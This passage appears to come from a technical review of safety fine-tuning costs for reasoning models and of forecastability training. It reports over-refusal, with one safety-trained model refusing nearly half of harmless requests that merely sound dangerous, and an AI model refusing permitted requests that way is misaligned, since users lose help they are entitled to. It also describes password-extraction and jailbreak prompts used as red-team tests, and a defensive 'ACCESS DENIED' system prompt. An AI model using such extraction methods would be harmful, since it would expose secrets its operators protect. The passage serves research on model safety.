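For s1.1, the tax was 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. The tax is measured against the model just before safety training, so the 7.1 points count as a loss even though s1.1 was still 15.6 points better than the original Qwen model after SafeChain. Only losses on reasoning tasks count. The capability cost of forecastability training is defined in the same way, but with the model's main task in place of the reasoning tasks.

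### Two attempts to reduce it

Xie and colleagues tested the idea that unfamiliar text causes the damage. In their method, distribution-grounded refinement, the model rewrites the chain of thought and the answer of each safety example separately, in its own words, and then trains on the rewritten versions. The researchers keep the original wherever the rewrite is longer than 5,000 tokens or comments on the instructions instead of following them.

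They applied this to DirectRefusal and two other datasets, using the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. The table gives average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks, the average share of safe replies on three safety benchmarks, and the harmful score on the test questions that Huang and colleagues used.

| Training examples | Reasoning (%) | Safe replies (%) | Harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
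| None | 57.8 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 96.3 | 1.9 |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7 | 98.4 | 17.1 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 98.1 | 4.8 |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1 | 98.4 | 40.0 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 98.4 | 39.9 |

Rewriting recovered 30 of the 39 points lost with DirectRefusal, but only 3 of the 17 lost with STAR-1. The remaining loss was between 9 and 16 points. With DirectRefusal, rewriting also made the model less safe, mostly against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), where the share of safe replies fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. The 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Its average reasoning score was 68.4% before safety training, 47.0% after training on the original examples and 60.1% after training on the rewritten ones. Its share of safe replies to jailbreaks was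 91.6% with the original examples and 82.0% with the rewritten ones.

Xie and colleagues support their explanation with an experiment that kept the number of examples at 600 and raised the share of rewritten ones from none to all. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's answers stayed closer to its answers from before training. These results fit the explanation, but rewriting also replaces one stock sentence with hundreds of different ones, so some of the gain may come from greater variety.

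The paper's best result came from QLoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less memory because it trains a small set of added weights on a compressed copy of the model. With the rewritten DirectRefusal examples, the smaller model gave 98.7% safe replies and averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly higher than before training, so the tax was zero by the formal definition. The experiment would be worth repeating, because the comparison run with the original examples left all three safety scores exactly where they had been before training, as if the model had not been trained.

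Sun and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead of examples to copy. After a short warm-up on 100 examples, their method, SAVeR², rewards the model for recognising harmful intent in its chain of thought, avoiding harmful content, giving an answer consistent with its reasoning, and offering useful advice when it refuses. GPT-4o grades the model on these criteria. The model also trains on reasoning tasks at the same time, and the method adjusts each training step so that the safety training does not work against the reasoning training.

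The adjustment uses two gradients, g_s for the safety loss and g_r for the reasoning loss. If their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, a step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. In that case, the method replaces g_s with

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

which removes the part of g_s that points against g_r. For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−1, 1), the safety gradient becomes (0, 1). A very small step in the new direction leaves reasoning unharmed. Real steps are not that small, so some tax can still build up, but Sun and colleagues prove a limit on it that depends on the squared size of the steps.

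In practice the protection is weaker than the proof suggests. It can only cover reasoning tasks like those in the training data. To keep more of the safety gradient, the method also drops the reasoning examples that conflict most with that gradient, which are the ones that most need protection.

Safety fine-tuning raised the average safety score of the 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average on five general benchmarks slipped from 65.5 to 64.8. The general average rose slightly for the versions with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Some individual scores still fell more sharply. On one coding benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 39.8% to 33.7%.

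Two standard reinforcement learning methods with a single safety reward also lowered this model's scores by less than four points on average, although they improved its safety less. Huang and colleagues had left open whether their findings would carry over to reinforcement learning. The models and benchmarks differ, but the loss looks much smaller with reinforcement learning. Leaving out the gradient adjustment lowered SAVeR²'s scores by 2.5 points on MATH500 and 1.2 on the coding benchmark, so the adjustment helps but is not the main reason the loss is small.

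Much of the cost seems to have shifted to harmless requests, which the model refuses more often. Sun and colleagues tested it on requests that sound dangerous but are not. It refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% after SAVeR². Adding harmless requests to the training lowered this to 22.3%, but the average on two safety benchmarks fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. The main results appear to come from the version that refuses nearly half, since its scores on those benchmarks match the reported ones. The formal definition does not count these refusals, because mathematics and coding problems rarely sound dangerous. By that definition, both methods make the trade-off much milder than Huang and colleagues found. Average performance did not fall in the QLoRA run or in the SAVeR² models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, though refusals of harmless requests may still have risen.

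### Training on the worst cases

Ordinary training minimises an average, so many very safe replies can offset one terrible reply. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to safety methods that only limit average harm. A developer who worries about rare disasters may therefore want to train against them specifically, and there are several ways to give the worst cases more weight.

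Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.1, training on CVaR uses only the worst 10% of outcomes. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average.

Group-robust training divides the data into groups in advance and minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest. The groups can be sources of data or, as in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), levels of difficulty. The worst group changes as the model learns. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, counted an average of 41 changes per 1,000 steps when models learned from example replies and 20 in reinforcement learning. Their method keeps a running estimate of each group's loss, adds a bonus for groups it has not checked recently, and samples the group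 with the highest total.

A tilted loss, the subject of *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), puts extra weight on high losses without ignoring the rest. For losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_N and a tilt t, it is

(1/t) log[(exp(tℓ₁) + … + exp(tℓ_N)) / N]

As t approaches zero this becomes the average, and as t grows it approaches the single highest loss.

Suppose model A has a loss of 1 on nine inputs and 6 on a tenth, the only one from a rare group. Model B has a loss of 2 on all ten.

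| What training minimises | Model A | Model B | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.5 | 2 | A |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 6 | 2 | B |
| Loss of the worst group | 6 | 2 | B |
| Tilted loss, t = 0.1 | 1.63 | 2 | A |
| Tilted loss, t = 1 | 3.76 | 2 | B |

Choosing B means accepting a higher average loss. More generally, if training finds the best model, no other objective can give a lower average loss on the training data than minimizing that average directly. This doesn't extend to new inputs, where focusing on hard cases can also lower the average loss, so the size of the effect on average loss has to be measured.

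*FinRegQA-EU* (2026) summarises older group-robust work as making accuracy much better on the worst group and slightly worse on average. The measurements for language models are mostly on small ones. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, modified RLHF so that, after an initial phase, it trained only on the lowest-scoring replies in each batch. One task was to continue a film review in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary RLHF. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed sample of text, was 47.4 instead of 44.3, or 7% worse. With the larger GPT-J, perplexity was 4% worse. When α, the share of replies used for training, was reduced from 0.4 to 0.2, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 46.3 to 48.6. However, the average reward on the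 test prompts also rose, from 1.57 to 1.76.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained the 70-million-parameter Pythia model with the same method at several values of α. On the film reviews, training on the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% raised the average score of the worst fifth of replies from 0.29 to 0.66. The average over the worst four-fifths, which is close to the overall average, fell from 0.89 to 0.79, but the standard deviations across five runs were about 0.25, so the drop could be noise. On the other two tasks, which involved toxic and harmful replies, training on the worst 10% gave better scores on both measures. Liu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes α as a setting, and it scored 0.67 or 0.90 on the film reviews depending on the setting. A developer can therefore choose after training whether to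 favour the worst replies or the average, but cannot get both at once.

These costs are modest and do not always appear. But the measurements cover only sentiment, toxicity, harmfulness and fluency, so they do not show how the same training would affect a large model's reasoning.

### Why lower scores can still give a poor forecast

If safety fine-tuning lowers every risk score by the same amount, the tail forecast and the actual worst score also fall by that amount, so the forecast error doesn't change. The error shrinks if the scores also move closer together, and it can grow if common inputs improve more than rare ones.

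For example, suppose the fit set contains only common prompts, and the forecast score for the worst prompt in deployment is 0, which means a 37% chance of failure. The actual worst prompt is of a rare kind and scores 1, which means a 69% chance. Safety training then lowers every common prompt's score by 2 and every rare prompt's by 0.5. The forecast falls to 0.06%, but the actual chance of failure falls only to 55%. The model is safer on every prompt, and it meets the strict standard that Chittepu and colleagues aim for, which requires the distribution of harm to be no worse at any quantile. But a developer who would not have released the model at a forecast of 37% might well release it at 0.06%.

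Safety training often works unevenly. When Xie and colleagues trained the smaller s1.1 model on the rewritten DirectRefusal examples, unsafe replies to a standard set of harmful requests fell from 72% to 1%, while unsafe replies to jailbreaks fell only from 51% to 9%. If jailbreaks were rare enough to be missing from the fit set, the forecast would reflect the improvement on standard requests, even though the worst case would depend on the smaller improvement on jailbreaks.

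Training on the worst cases may narrow such a gap, but only for inputs the developer has collected. The worst 10% of an ordinary batch will seldom include a prompt that occurs once in 100,000, and group-robust training requires someone to have already identified the rare group. A developer can therefore give up several points of reasoning accuracy for a safer model and still be unable to forecast its worst failure.

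## Costs and gains in two controlled tests

Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecastability training, which directly targets how well a model's failures can be forecast, on a language model that guards a password and an agent that crosses a grid. Both were small enough to measure in detail. The researchers compared its effects on capability, worst-case risk and forecast error with those of direct risk minimization and post-hoc calibration. Neither test showed much loss of capability with exact risk scores, but there was a large loss in the gridworld when they replaced those scores with estimates from a few trial runs.

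### Training on the forecast error

Each training step uses one or more task sets, such as all the prompts that attack one password. The program splits each set at random into a fit set and a deployment set, fits the usual line to the top ten fit scores, and compares the line with the highest deployment scores. The loss is

w₁(Q₁ − Y₁)² + w₂(Q₂ − Y₂)² + …

where Y₁ is the highest deployment score, Y₂ is the second highest, and so on, and each Q is the score that the line gives at the same rarity. The sum covers only ranks rarer than any in the fit set. The weights w make each tenfold increase in deployment size count equally. The line's slope and intercept are formulas in the ten fit scores, and every score depends on the model's parameters, so gradient descent can reduce this loss like any other.

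Because the forecast tends to be too high, training can lower this loss by making the model riskier. The improving-only mask prevents this by blocking any training signal that would raise a risk score. A deployment score then affects training only where the forecast line is too low, and the signal there pushes the score down.

In an early trial on the password game, five training runs without the mask cut the average squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 (in squared orders of magnitude), but the typical chance of a leak on the worst prompt rose from about 11% to 55%. With the mask, that chance fell to about three in a trillion, but the squared error rose to 6.4. Those runs kept the same split of each task set throughout, so the model could treat the prompts in the fit set differently from the rest. The main experiments drew a new split at every step and trained for four times as many steps, and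 they both improved the forecast and lowered the risk.

The loss also includes a term to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour. In the password game, this term penalises KL divergence between the trained model's next-token probabilities and the original model's. In the gridworld, it rewards doing well on the main task, which affects how to interpret the capability results there.

### The password game

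The system prompt gave Qwen3-0.6B a password, a single-token lowercase word, with instructions never to reveal, hint at or encode it. The risk score came from the probability that the reply would begin with the password.

For each of 40 passwords, the researchers had 1,870 prompts meant to extract it. All but six came from four families of moderately effective tricks, such as asking for the word indirectly. The researchers had optimized the other six against the model and that password. Each fit set held 44 prompts and each deployment set held 891, so a deployment set contained about three optimized prompts, while a fit set had roughly an 87% chance of containing none.

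The researchers trained the model on 33 passwords and tested it on the other seven. They repeated the experiment ten times, with a new random split of the passwords each time, and ran each baseline five times. Direct risk minimization used the same pool of prompts, the same KL penalty and a similar amount of computation, but it simply lowered the probability of the password on every prompt.

Forecastability training cut the average squared forecast error from 3.08 to 0.070. The root-mean-square error fell from a factor of about 57 to a factor of about 1.8. Schwarzer and Niekum report a 60-fold improvement, which is the average across ten runs of the original model's squared error divided by the trained model's. The median run improved 46-fold. Direct risk minimization and calibration each improved the forecast less than 6-fold. The first version of the paper gave a baseline improvement of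 about 16-fold, which the researchers later corrected, so the advantage of forecastability training is larger than it first appeared.

Forecastability training and direct risk minimization both lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. With forecastability training, it fell from about 7% to less than one in 10⁴⁰. Forecastability training also changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts less than direct risk minimization did. This suggests a smaller loss of capability, but a small change in these probabilities does not guarantee good replies.

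A method aimed at the forecast probably matched one aimed at risk because the mask directs much of the training at the same dangerous prompts, especially when the small test has missed them. The researchers checked this on random splits of the test passwords at four model sizes, counting an optimized prompt as dangerous if it had originally succeeded more than half the time. When the deployment set contained a dangerous prompt, the small test's top ten fit scores included none 89.5% of the time. In those cases, the mask let through the signal to lower the riskiest deployment prompt's score 98.3% of the time, compared with 3.5% when the top ten did include a dangerous prompt.

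The tiny leak probabilities also weaken the case for forecasting. When the probability is below one in 10⁴⁰, even large forecast errors don't matter, and direct risk minimization gets the model to that point without any forecasting. (The figure covers only the first token of the reply, not the whole reply.) The experiment shows that training can make forecasts accurate for passwords the model never trained on, but not that these forecasts lead a developer to make better release decisions.

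### Models with up to 8 billion parameters

In the first test at a larger scale, on Qwen3-8B, forecastability training improved the forecast by a factor of only 1.44 on average (1.19, 1.93 and 1.21 in the three runs). Calibration alone improved it by a factor of 1.08, and the two together by 1.65. In the first version of the paper, Schwarzer and Niekum took this as a hint that larger models are easier to forecast to begin with, which would leave less to gain. Their later experiments point to two other, more ordinary causes.

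The 8B model leaked the password too often for failures to be rare. Of the 6,237 deployment prompts for the test passwords, between 170 and 263 had a better than 10% chance of success, depending on the run. Only about 20 of the prompts were optimized, so most of the leaks came from the ordinary tricks. At that rate, a fit set of 44 contains one or two such prompts on average. The fitted line then starts near the top of the scale, where its error can't be large, and the original model's squared error was only 1.18.

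The other cause was too little training. The researchers kept the same prompts and trained for longer, or with a higher learning rate (which sets the size of each step).

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Improvement factor in each run | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 1.19, 1.93, 1.21 | 1.44 |
| 600 steps | 3.6, 9.6, 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 200 steps, triple learning rate | 7.8, 18.1, 22.4 | 16.1 |
| 200 steps, triple learning rate, 8 passwords per step instead of 33 | 14.2, 64.7, 23.1 | 34.0 |

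With the harder training in the last row, the forecast's average squared error fell to 0.049, lower than the small model's 0.070. But the researchers did not measure how far any of these four versions had drifted on ordinary prompts, so the effect of harder training on the model's ordinary behavior is unknown.

To make failures rare again, the researchers wrote a stricter system prompt. It tells the model to treat the user as untrusted and answer every extraction attempt with "ACCESS DENIED.", and gives three examples. The researchers then optimized new prompts against these instructions and dropped one family of ordinary prompts that could still succeed too often. The original models' forecasts were now off by about four to six orders of magnitude on average, which left much more room for improvement.

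| Qwen3 model | Runs | Improvement factors | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10 | 49 to 1,801 | 510 | 170 |
| 1.7B | 3 | 186; 1,335; 73 | 532 | 403 |
| 4B | 3 | 438; 3,820; 240 | 1,499 | 1,162 |
| 8B | 3 | 6; 162; 224 | 131 | 65 |

All 19 runs improved the forecast, but the mean improvement factors are a poor guide to how much improvement to expect. The factor becomes very large when the trained model's error is tiny, and one such run can dominate an average of three. For the 0.6B model, dividing the average error before training by the average error after it gives 171 instead of 510. The 8B result also depends on which saved copy of the model the researchers evaluated. They chose the copy with the lowest error on the training passwords, and the copies from the end of training had an average improvement factor of only 29.5.

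A single password can strongly affect these factors, as happened in the weakest 8B run. For one of its seven test passwords, the original forecast was almost exact, but the trained model's forecast was four orders of magnitude too high, an error in the safe direction. That password accounted for 92% of the run's remaining error.

Absolute errors allow a fairer comparison with direct risk minimization. At 4B, its average squared error was 0.560, against 0.113 for forecastability training, so the forecasts were typically wrong by factors of about 5.6 and 2.2. At 8B, the squared errors were 7.71 and 0.97, or factors of about 600 and 10. The effect of direct risk minimization also varied widely. It improved the 4B forecasts between 56-fold and 350-fold, which are large gains for a method that does not target forecast accuracy. At 8B, it made the forecast worse in one run and improved it 218-fold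 in another, against 162-fold for forecastability training.

Even so, the 0.113 at 4B is well above the 0.009 scored by always predicting 100% for the original model, so the case for training here depends on getting both an accurate forecast and a much safer model.

The gains also do not depend on the exact line used in training. Schwarzer and Niekum made new forecasts from the saved scores with five variants of the method, including lines through the top five or top twenty scores and a generalized Pareto fit. At 0.6B, the variants' average errors fell by factors of 153 to 267, compared with 171 for the method used in training. At 4B, they fell by factors of 309 to 632. If training had only fitted the model to one formula, errors under the other formulas should have fallen much less. However, all the formulas extrapolate from the top scores in broadly similar ways.

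### The gridworld

In the second test, the agent starts at least five steps from a goal on an 8-by-8 grid and has ten moves to reach it. It gains 1 point for reaching the goal, and loses 0.01 for each move and 1 for hitting a trap. Its return is its total points. The risk score is its regret, the best possible average return on that grid minus the agent's own average return. The grids are small enough that a computer can calculate both averages exactly. Most grids have no traps. A rare kind is packed with them, but the agent can see where they are.

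The agent was a small neural network already trained on 192 grids. The researchers fine-tuned it on 20 pairs of fit and deployment sets, then tested it on five new pairs. Each fine-tuning pair had 96 grids in the fit set and 1,920 in the deployment set. They ran forecastability training 30 times and each baseline ten times. Direct risk minimization here meant lowering average regret, which is the same as maximizing average return because the best possible return on each grid is fixed.

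| Change from the original agent | Forecastability training | Return maximization | Calibration only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared forecast error | 14 times lower | 15 times lower | 6 times lower |
| The same, with calibration added | 52 times lower | 26 times lower | – |
| Mean return | up 27% | up 18% | unchanged |
| Worst-case regret | down to 1/3.5 | down to 1/2.6 | unchanged |

Before calibration, ordinary training for the main task (return maximization) improved the forecast as much as the more complicated forecastability training did. Forecastability training gave more accurate forecasts only after calibration, which suggests that its remaining errors were more regular and so easier to correct with a formula. A developer who already planned to calibrate would get half the squared error by using it instead of return maximization.

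The capability result is more surprising, because the agent's mean return rose more than it did under training for return alone. This is partly because the original agent wasn't very good. In a related set of ten runs, its mean return was about 0.76, while a perfect agent could average at most about 0.95, since the goal is at least five moves away and each move lowers the return by 0.01. Almost any sensible fine-tuning could have closed some of that gap.

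The loss also rewarded mean return on the practice grids that the researchers used to measure capability, so the agent was still training on its capability test. This can't explain why one method gained 27% and the other 18%, because return maximization had the same reward. But neither figure measures side effects on tasks outside the training, which is what a developer would want to know.

In the gridworld, risk and capability are almost the same thing. High regret means doing the main task badly, so lowering it makes the agent more capable by definition. Forecastability training concentrates on the grids with the highest regret, where the agent has the most to gain. This could help, but it isn't guaranteed to. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025), on choosing training tasks for agents, warns that tasks with high regret may teach an agent little or nothing.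 It describes an alternative measure, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving the task. This measure favours tasks the agent solves about half the time over those that are hopeless or already easy.

None of this applies to the password game, where keeping a secret and answering ordinary questions are separate skills. Developers of chat models have no reason to expect forecastability training to make their models more capable.

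### When the scores are only estimates

Developers can't calculate regret exactly for most real agents, so they have to let the agent attempt each task several times and average the returns. Schwarzer and Niekum repeated the gridworld experiment this way, scoring each grid by its average return over a fixed number of attempts, or episodes, with the sign reversed so that higher still meant worse. They updated the agent with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes actions more likely if they came from better-than-usual episodes. The final evaluation still used exact scores, so any damage came from the training rather than from noise in the evaluation. Each setting had 600 updates and ten runs.

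| Episodes per grid | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement factor of the forecast | 6.5 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 21.8 | 29.7 |
| Mean return (about 0.76 before training) | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

With one episode per grid, the agent lost nearly four-fifths of its mean return, which is a severe loss of capability. Hardly any of the grids in this measurement contain traps, so the agent must have lost most of that return by failing to reach the goal. If a success scores about 0.93 and a failure scores −0.10 because of wasted moves, the agent went from reaching the goal on about 83% of grids to about 25%.

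A developer who tracked only the other two outcomes, forecast error and worst-case regret, would have called the run a success. The forecast improved 6.5-fold, and worst-case regret fell by a factor of 2.4 to 3.7 at every number of episodes. On a trap-filled grid, an agent that wanders but avoids the traps forfeits only about one point, while one that enters several traps could lose much more. This may explain how the agent became safer in the worst case even though it became nearly useless at its job.

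Ranking noise is a likely cause. The training signal goes only to the tasks with the highest scores. With one episode per grid, a grid where the agent had bad luck can get the same score as one where it always fails. By the estimate above, the original agent would fail on about 16 of the 96 grids in a fit set, and most of those failures would get the same score. If they were largely due to luck, the top ten would be close to a random draw from the 16. Schwarzer and Niekum found that one-episode scores identified only about 16% of the tasks that truly belonged at the top, compared with 68% for 32-episode scores.

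*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in methods that select training tasks by approximate regret. The approximations fail to identify the hard tasks, and the problem gets worse as the environment gets larger. It may therefore be milder in an 8-by-8 grid than in larger environments.

But ranking noise may not be the only cause. Every setting had the same number of updates, so the one-episode agent also learned from far fewer episodes per grid, and the experiment can't separate the effect of bad rankings from the effect of having less data. Training on the worst cases wastes data anyway. *Return Capping* (2025) points out that the usual way of training agents on CVaR discards every episode outside the worst fraction, and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026)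 adds that the agent then learns nothing from its successes. Forecastability training is selective in much the same way, though the reward for mean return should offset some of the waste.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is often less sensitive to the number of attempts. In *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026), raising the number of attempts per problem from 1 to 64 improved language models' results only slightly on two sets of mathematics problems. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) found a larger effect on one task, where a model's score rose from 0.17 with 8 attempts to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. On another task, the score rose only from 0.53 to 0.64 over the whole range. In the gridworld, by contrast, too few episodes left the agent much worse than before it trained.

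Using more episodes solved the problem in this small environment. With 8 or 16 per grid, mean return ended above its starting level, and the forecast improved more than under return maximization, where it improved 7.6-fold and 10.4-fold. These averages are noisy, with a standard error of 13.8 on the 29.7. Using 32 episodes brought no clear further gain. Mean return was 0.92 and the forecast improved 18-fold, but three of the ten runs became numerically unstable, so the researchers had to evaluate earlier copies of those agents.

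Calibration was less useful here than the exact-score results suggest. It lowered the squared error for forecastability training with 16 episodes from 0.88 to 0.73, but raised the error for return maximization from 2.24 to 2.79. For both methods, the calibrated forecasts were often nearly constant, which can be accurate here because all the task sets contained the same mixture of grids.

Estimated scores also slowed training. In a companion experiment, the researchers estimated the agent's return from eight episodes but used the exact best return to calculate regret. After 600 updates, the squared error was 1.08, about the same as the 1.18 that training on exact regret reached after 300. A developer can apparently make up for noisy scores with more computation, but an episode with a real agent might take minutes or hours, so 16 attempts at every task would take a long time.

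### Rare failures made to order

In both tests, Schwarzer and Niekum set the frequency of the dangerous inputs within the range where the forecast does worst. If the optimized prompts were ten times as common, about three-quarters of fit sets would include at least one. If they were a tenth as common, about three-quarters of deployment sets would contain none. The choice is still defensible, as they cite evidence that real prompts are long-tailed and that harmful ones cluster into distinct kinds. With enough kinds at different frequencies, some will probably fall in the worst range for any given pair of test and deployment sizes.

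The more serious limit is that the training data contained the same rare kind of input as the test. The model was trained on optimized prompts for 33 passwords and tested on optimized prompts for seven others, so it had to generalise to new passwords but not to a new kind of attack. If a kind of input is missing from both the training sets and the fit set, the loss does not push its scores down, and the forecast can be as wrong as before.

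A forecast can help even a developer who already has examples of the dangerous inputs and could test them separately, because each new password requires new examples, which take a lot of work to produce. After training, a random sample of 44 prompts was enough to forecast the worst case for a new password, even though it usually contained no optimized prompt. The forecast therefore saves that work, as long as future attacks resemble the old ones.

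Both tests also extrapolated only about 20-fold, from 44 prompts to 891 and from 96 grids to 1,920, which is far less than a large release would need. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the training on natural prompts too, with no rare kind planted among them. The forecasts improved in all 12 runs, but the trained models' replies had collapsed, so they do not count those runs as evidence that the method works on natural failures.

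## Measuring and limiting the loss of capability

The replies on natural prompts collapsed even though the researchers had measured how far training moved each model and kept that distance within a limit. The limit failed because they measured at the wrong token. Other ways of measuring a loss of capability also miss some losses.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | Any change in next-token probabilities | Whether the change did harm, and changes at other tokens or on other prompts |
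| Return on the main task | Worse performance on that task | Every other ability |
| Benchmarks | Loss of particular skills | Skills outside the benchmarks, and losses that gains elsewhere cancel out |
| Reading sampled replies | Empty, looping or garbled replies | Small losses, and wrong answers that read well |

Schwarzer and Niekum measured return in the gridworld. For language models, they relied on KL divergence and a small sample of replies, and they ran no standard capability benchmarks. Their study therefore does not show how much forecastability training reduces a language model's ability to do mathematics, write code or follow instructions.

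### KL divergence

KL divergence compares two probability distributions, P and Q, over the same outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)]

The sum runs over every outcome x. *MTRE* (2025) describes the result as the expected extra surprise from using Q as a model when the true distribution is P.

Suppose a model can begin its reply with only two tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry". The original model picks "Sure" 90% of the time, and the trained model picks each token half the time. With P as the original model and Q as the trained model, the KL divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 with natural logarithms. The divergence would be zero if training had changed nothing. Swapping P and Q gives 0.51, so the order matters. The divergence would be 0.37 whether the model had learned to refuse dangerous requests or had started refusing harmless ones, such as questions about cooking.

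If the trained model always begins with the same token, KL(trained‖original) is the negative log of the original model's probability for that token. A KL of 1.35 corresponds to a token that the original model chose 26% of the time, and 6.8 to one it chose 0.1% of the time.

The KL divergence between two models' whole replies is the sum, over all positions, of the expected KL divergence at each position (*Sparse but Critical*, 2026). Measuring at one token gives only one term of that sum, and the terms differ widely. In *LightReasoner* (2025), the divergence between a stronger model and a weaker one was below 0.1 at 60% of tokens and above 0.4 at 20%. Sun and colleagues measured at every position and averaged safety prompts and general prompts separately, which is much more informative than a single figure. Their trained model stayed far from the original throughout its replies to the safety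 prompts and close to it on the general ones.

Researchers disagree about how well KL divergence predicts lost ability. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, and measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In language models, with forgetting measured on six benchmarks, it accounted for 71%. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and loss across its models, methods and datasets. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was positive for models trained on news-style passages and mostly negative for those trained on biomedical documents, though each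 correlation was calculated from only six models. A large KL divergence is therefore a good reason to check for lost abilities, though a small one doesn't rule them out.

### One pair of models, two tokens

Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before they reply. With thinking enabled, the model's first token is normally a marker that opens a thinking block. With thinking disabled, the prompt already ends with an empty thinking block, so the model's first token begins the reply. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) also describes this use of an empty thinking block.

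In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum computed risk scores with thinking disabled, so training acted on the first token of the reply. But they measured the change to the model on 256 ordinary WildChat prompts with thinking enabled. The original model's first token on these prompts opens a thinking block 99.9% of the time. If a trained model did so 99% of the time, KL(original‖trained) at that token would be only about 0.007, however much its replies had changed. The researchers later measured the change at both this token and the first token of the reply.

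| Where they measured KL divergence | Forecastability training | Direct risk minimization | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generated token, thinking enabled | 0.0064 | 0.95 | 149 |
| First token of the reply, thinking disabled | 1.35 | 2.44 | 1.8 |

At the first generated token, direct risk minimization seemed to have changed the model 149 times as much as forecastability training had. At the token where training acted, the ratio was 1.8, and both methods had changed the model a lot.

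However, the 149 did reflect a real difference. The researchers gave each model 16 ordinary prompts with thinking enabled, and counted an answer as normal if the model closed its thinking block and then gave a reply that did not loop. The original model answered 15 normally. Across runs, the models from forecastability training answered 14 to 16 normally, and those from direct risk minimization answered 0 to 9. The most common failure in the second group was to finish reasoning and then end the turn without replying.

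This is encouraging for forecastability training, but the baseline is weak, since no developer would release a chat model that leaves at least seven of 16 prompts unanswered. The test also used the thinking mode, where forecastability training had barely changed the first token. Schwarzer and Niekum report no such sample with thinking disabled, where the divergence was 1.35. With only 16 prompts, a model that failed on 17% of ordinary prompts would still have about a 5% chance of answering them all normally. An answer can also count as normal without being correct.

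The figures for larger models also come from the first generated token, so they give little information about the replies as a whole. With the stricter system prompt, the KL divergence at 8 billion parameters was at most 0.0002 for forecastability training and between 0.027 and 0.635 for direct risk minimization.

According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a missing newline or trailing space in the prompt can significantly degrade a released model if it was trained with a slightly different template. Developers also need to keep the thinking mode the same for both models. On Qwen3-1.7B, *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found much higher KL divergence when only one model had thinking enabled. The safest approach is to use the exact template planned for release and measure each mode separately.

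### How the replies collapsed

In the password game, the KL penalty during training applied to the first token of the reply, where it could help, and only the later measurement was in the wrong place. In the first runs on toxic WildChat prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum misplaced the penalty too, applying it at the first generated token with thinking enabled. They trained Qwen3 models of four sizes, three times each, on the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For evaluation, they chose a saved copy of each model from those with a KL divergence of at most 0.7, also measured at the first generated token.

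Every chosen copy met the limit, but the KL divergences at the first token of the reply were 6.8, 13.2, 14.8 and 10.0 for the four sizes. On all 256 ordinary test prompts, every model from either method had a pair of asterisks as its most likely first token, with an average probability that rounded to 1.000. The researchers took one run at each of the three smaller sizes and sampled replies to 16 ordinary prompts. Whichever method had trained them, these models produced no usable replies and mostly printed asterisks.

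This was an easy way to satisfy the training objective, because a reply that begins with asterisks doesn't begin with an offensive word, and the penalty did nothing to preserve the other probabilities at that token. A stronger penalty would not have preserved them either. In single runs at 8 billion parameters, the measured divergence was 0.49 with the original penalty weight, 0.57 with four times that weight and 0.37 with ten times.

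These runs greatly reduced forecast error. At 4 billion parameters, the average squared error fell from 6.89 to 0.03 (in squared orders of magnitude). Schwarzer and Niekum rightly do not count this as evidence that the method works on natural prompts. The aim is to make a working model's failures easier to forecast, and these models no longer worked. Their highest probabilities of an offensive first word had fallen by 47 to 83 orders of magnitude, so the improved forecasts concerned differences that would never matter to a user.

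### Training with minimal change

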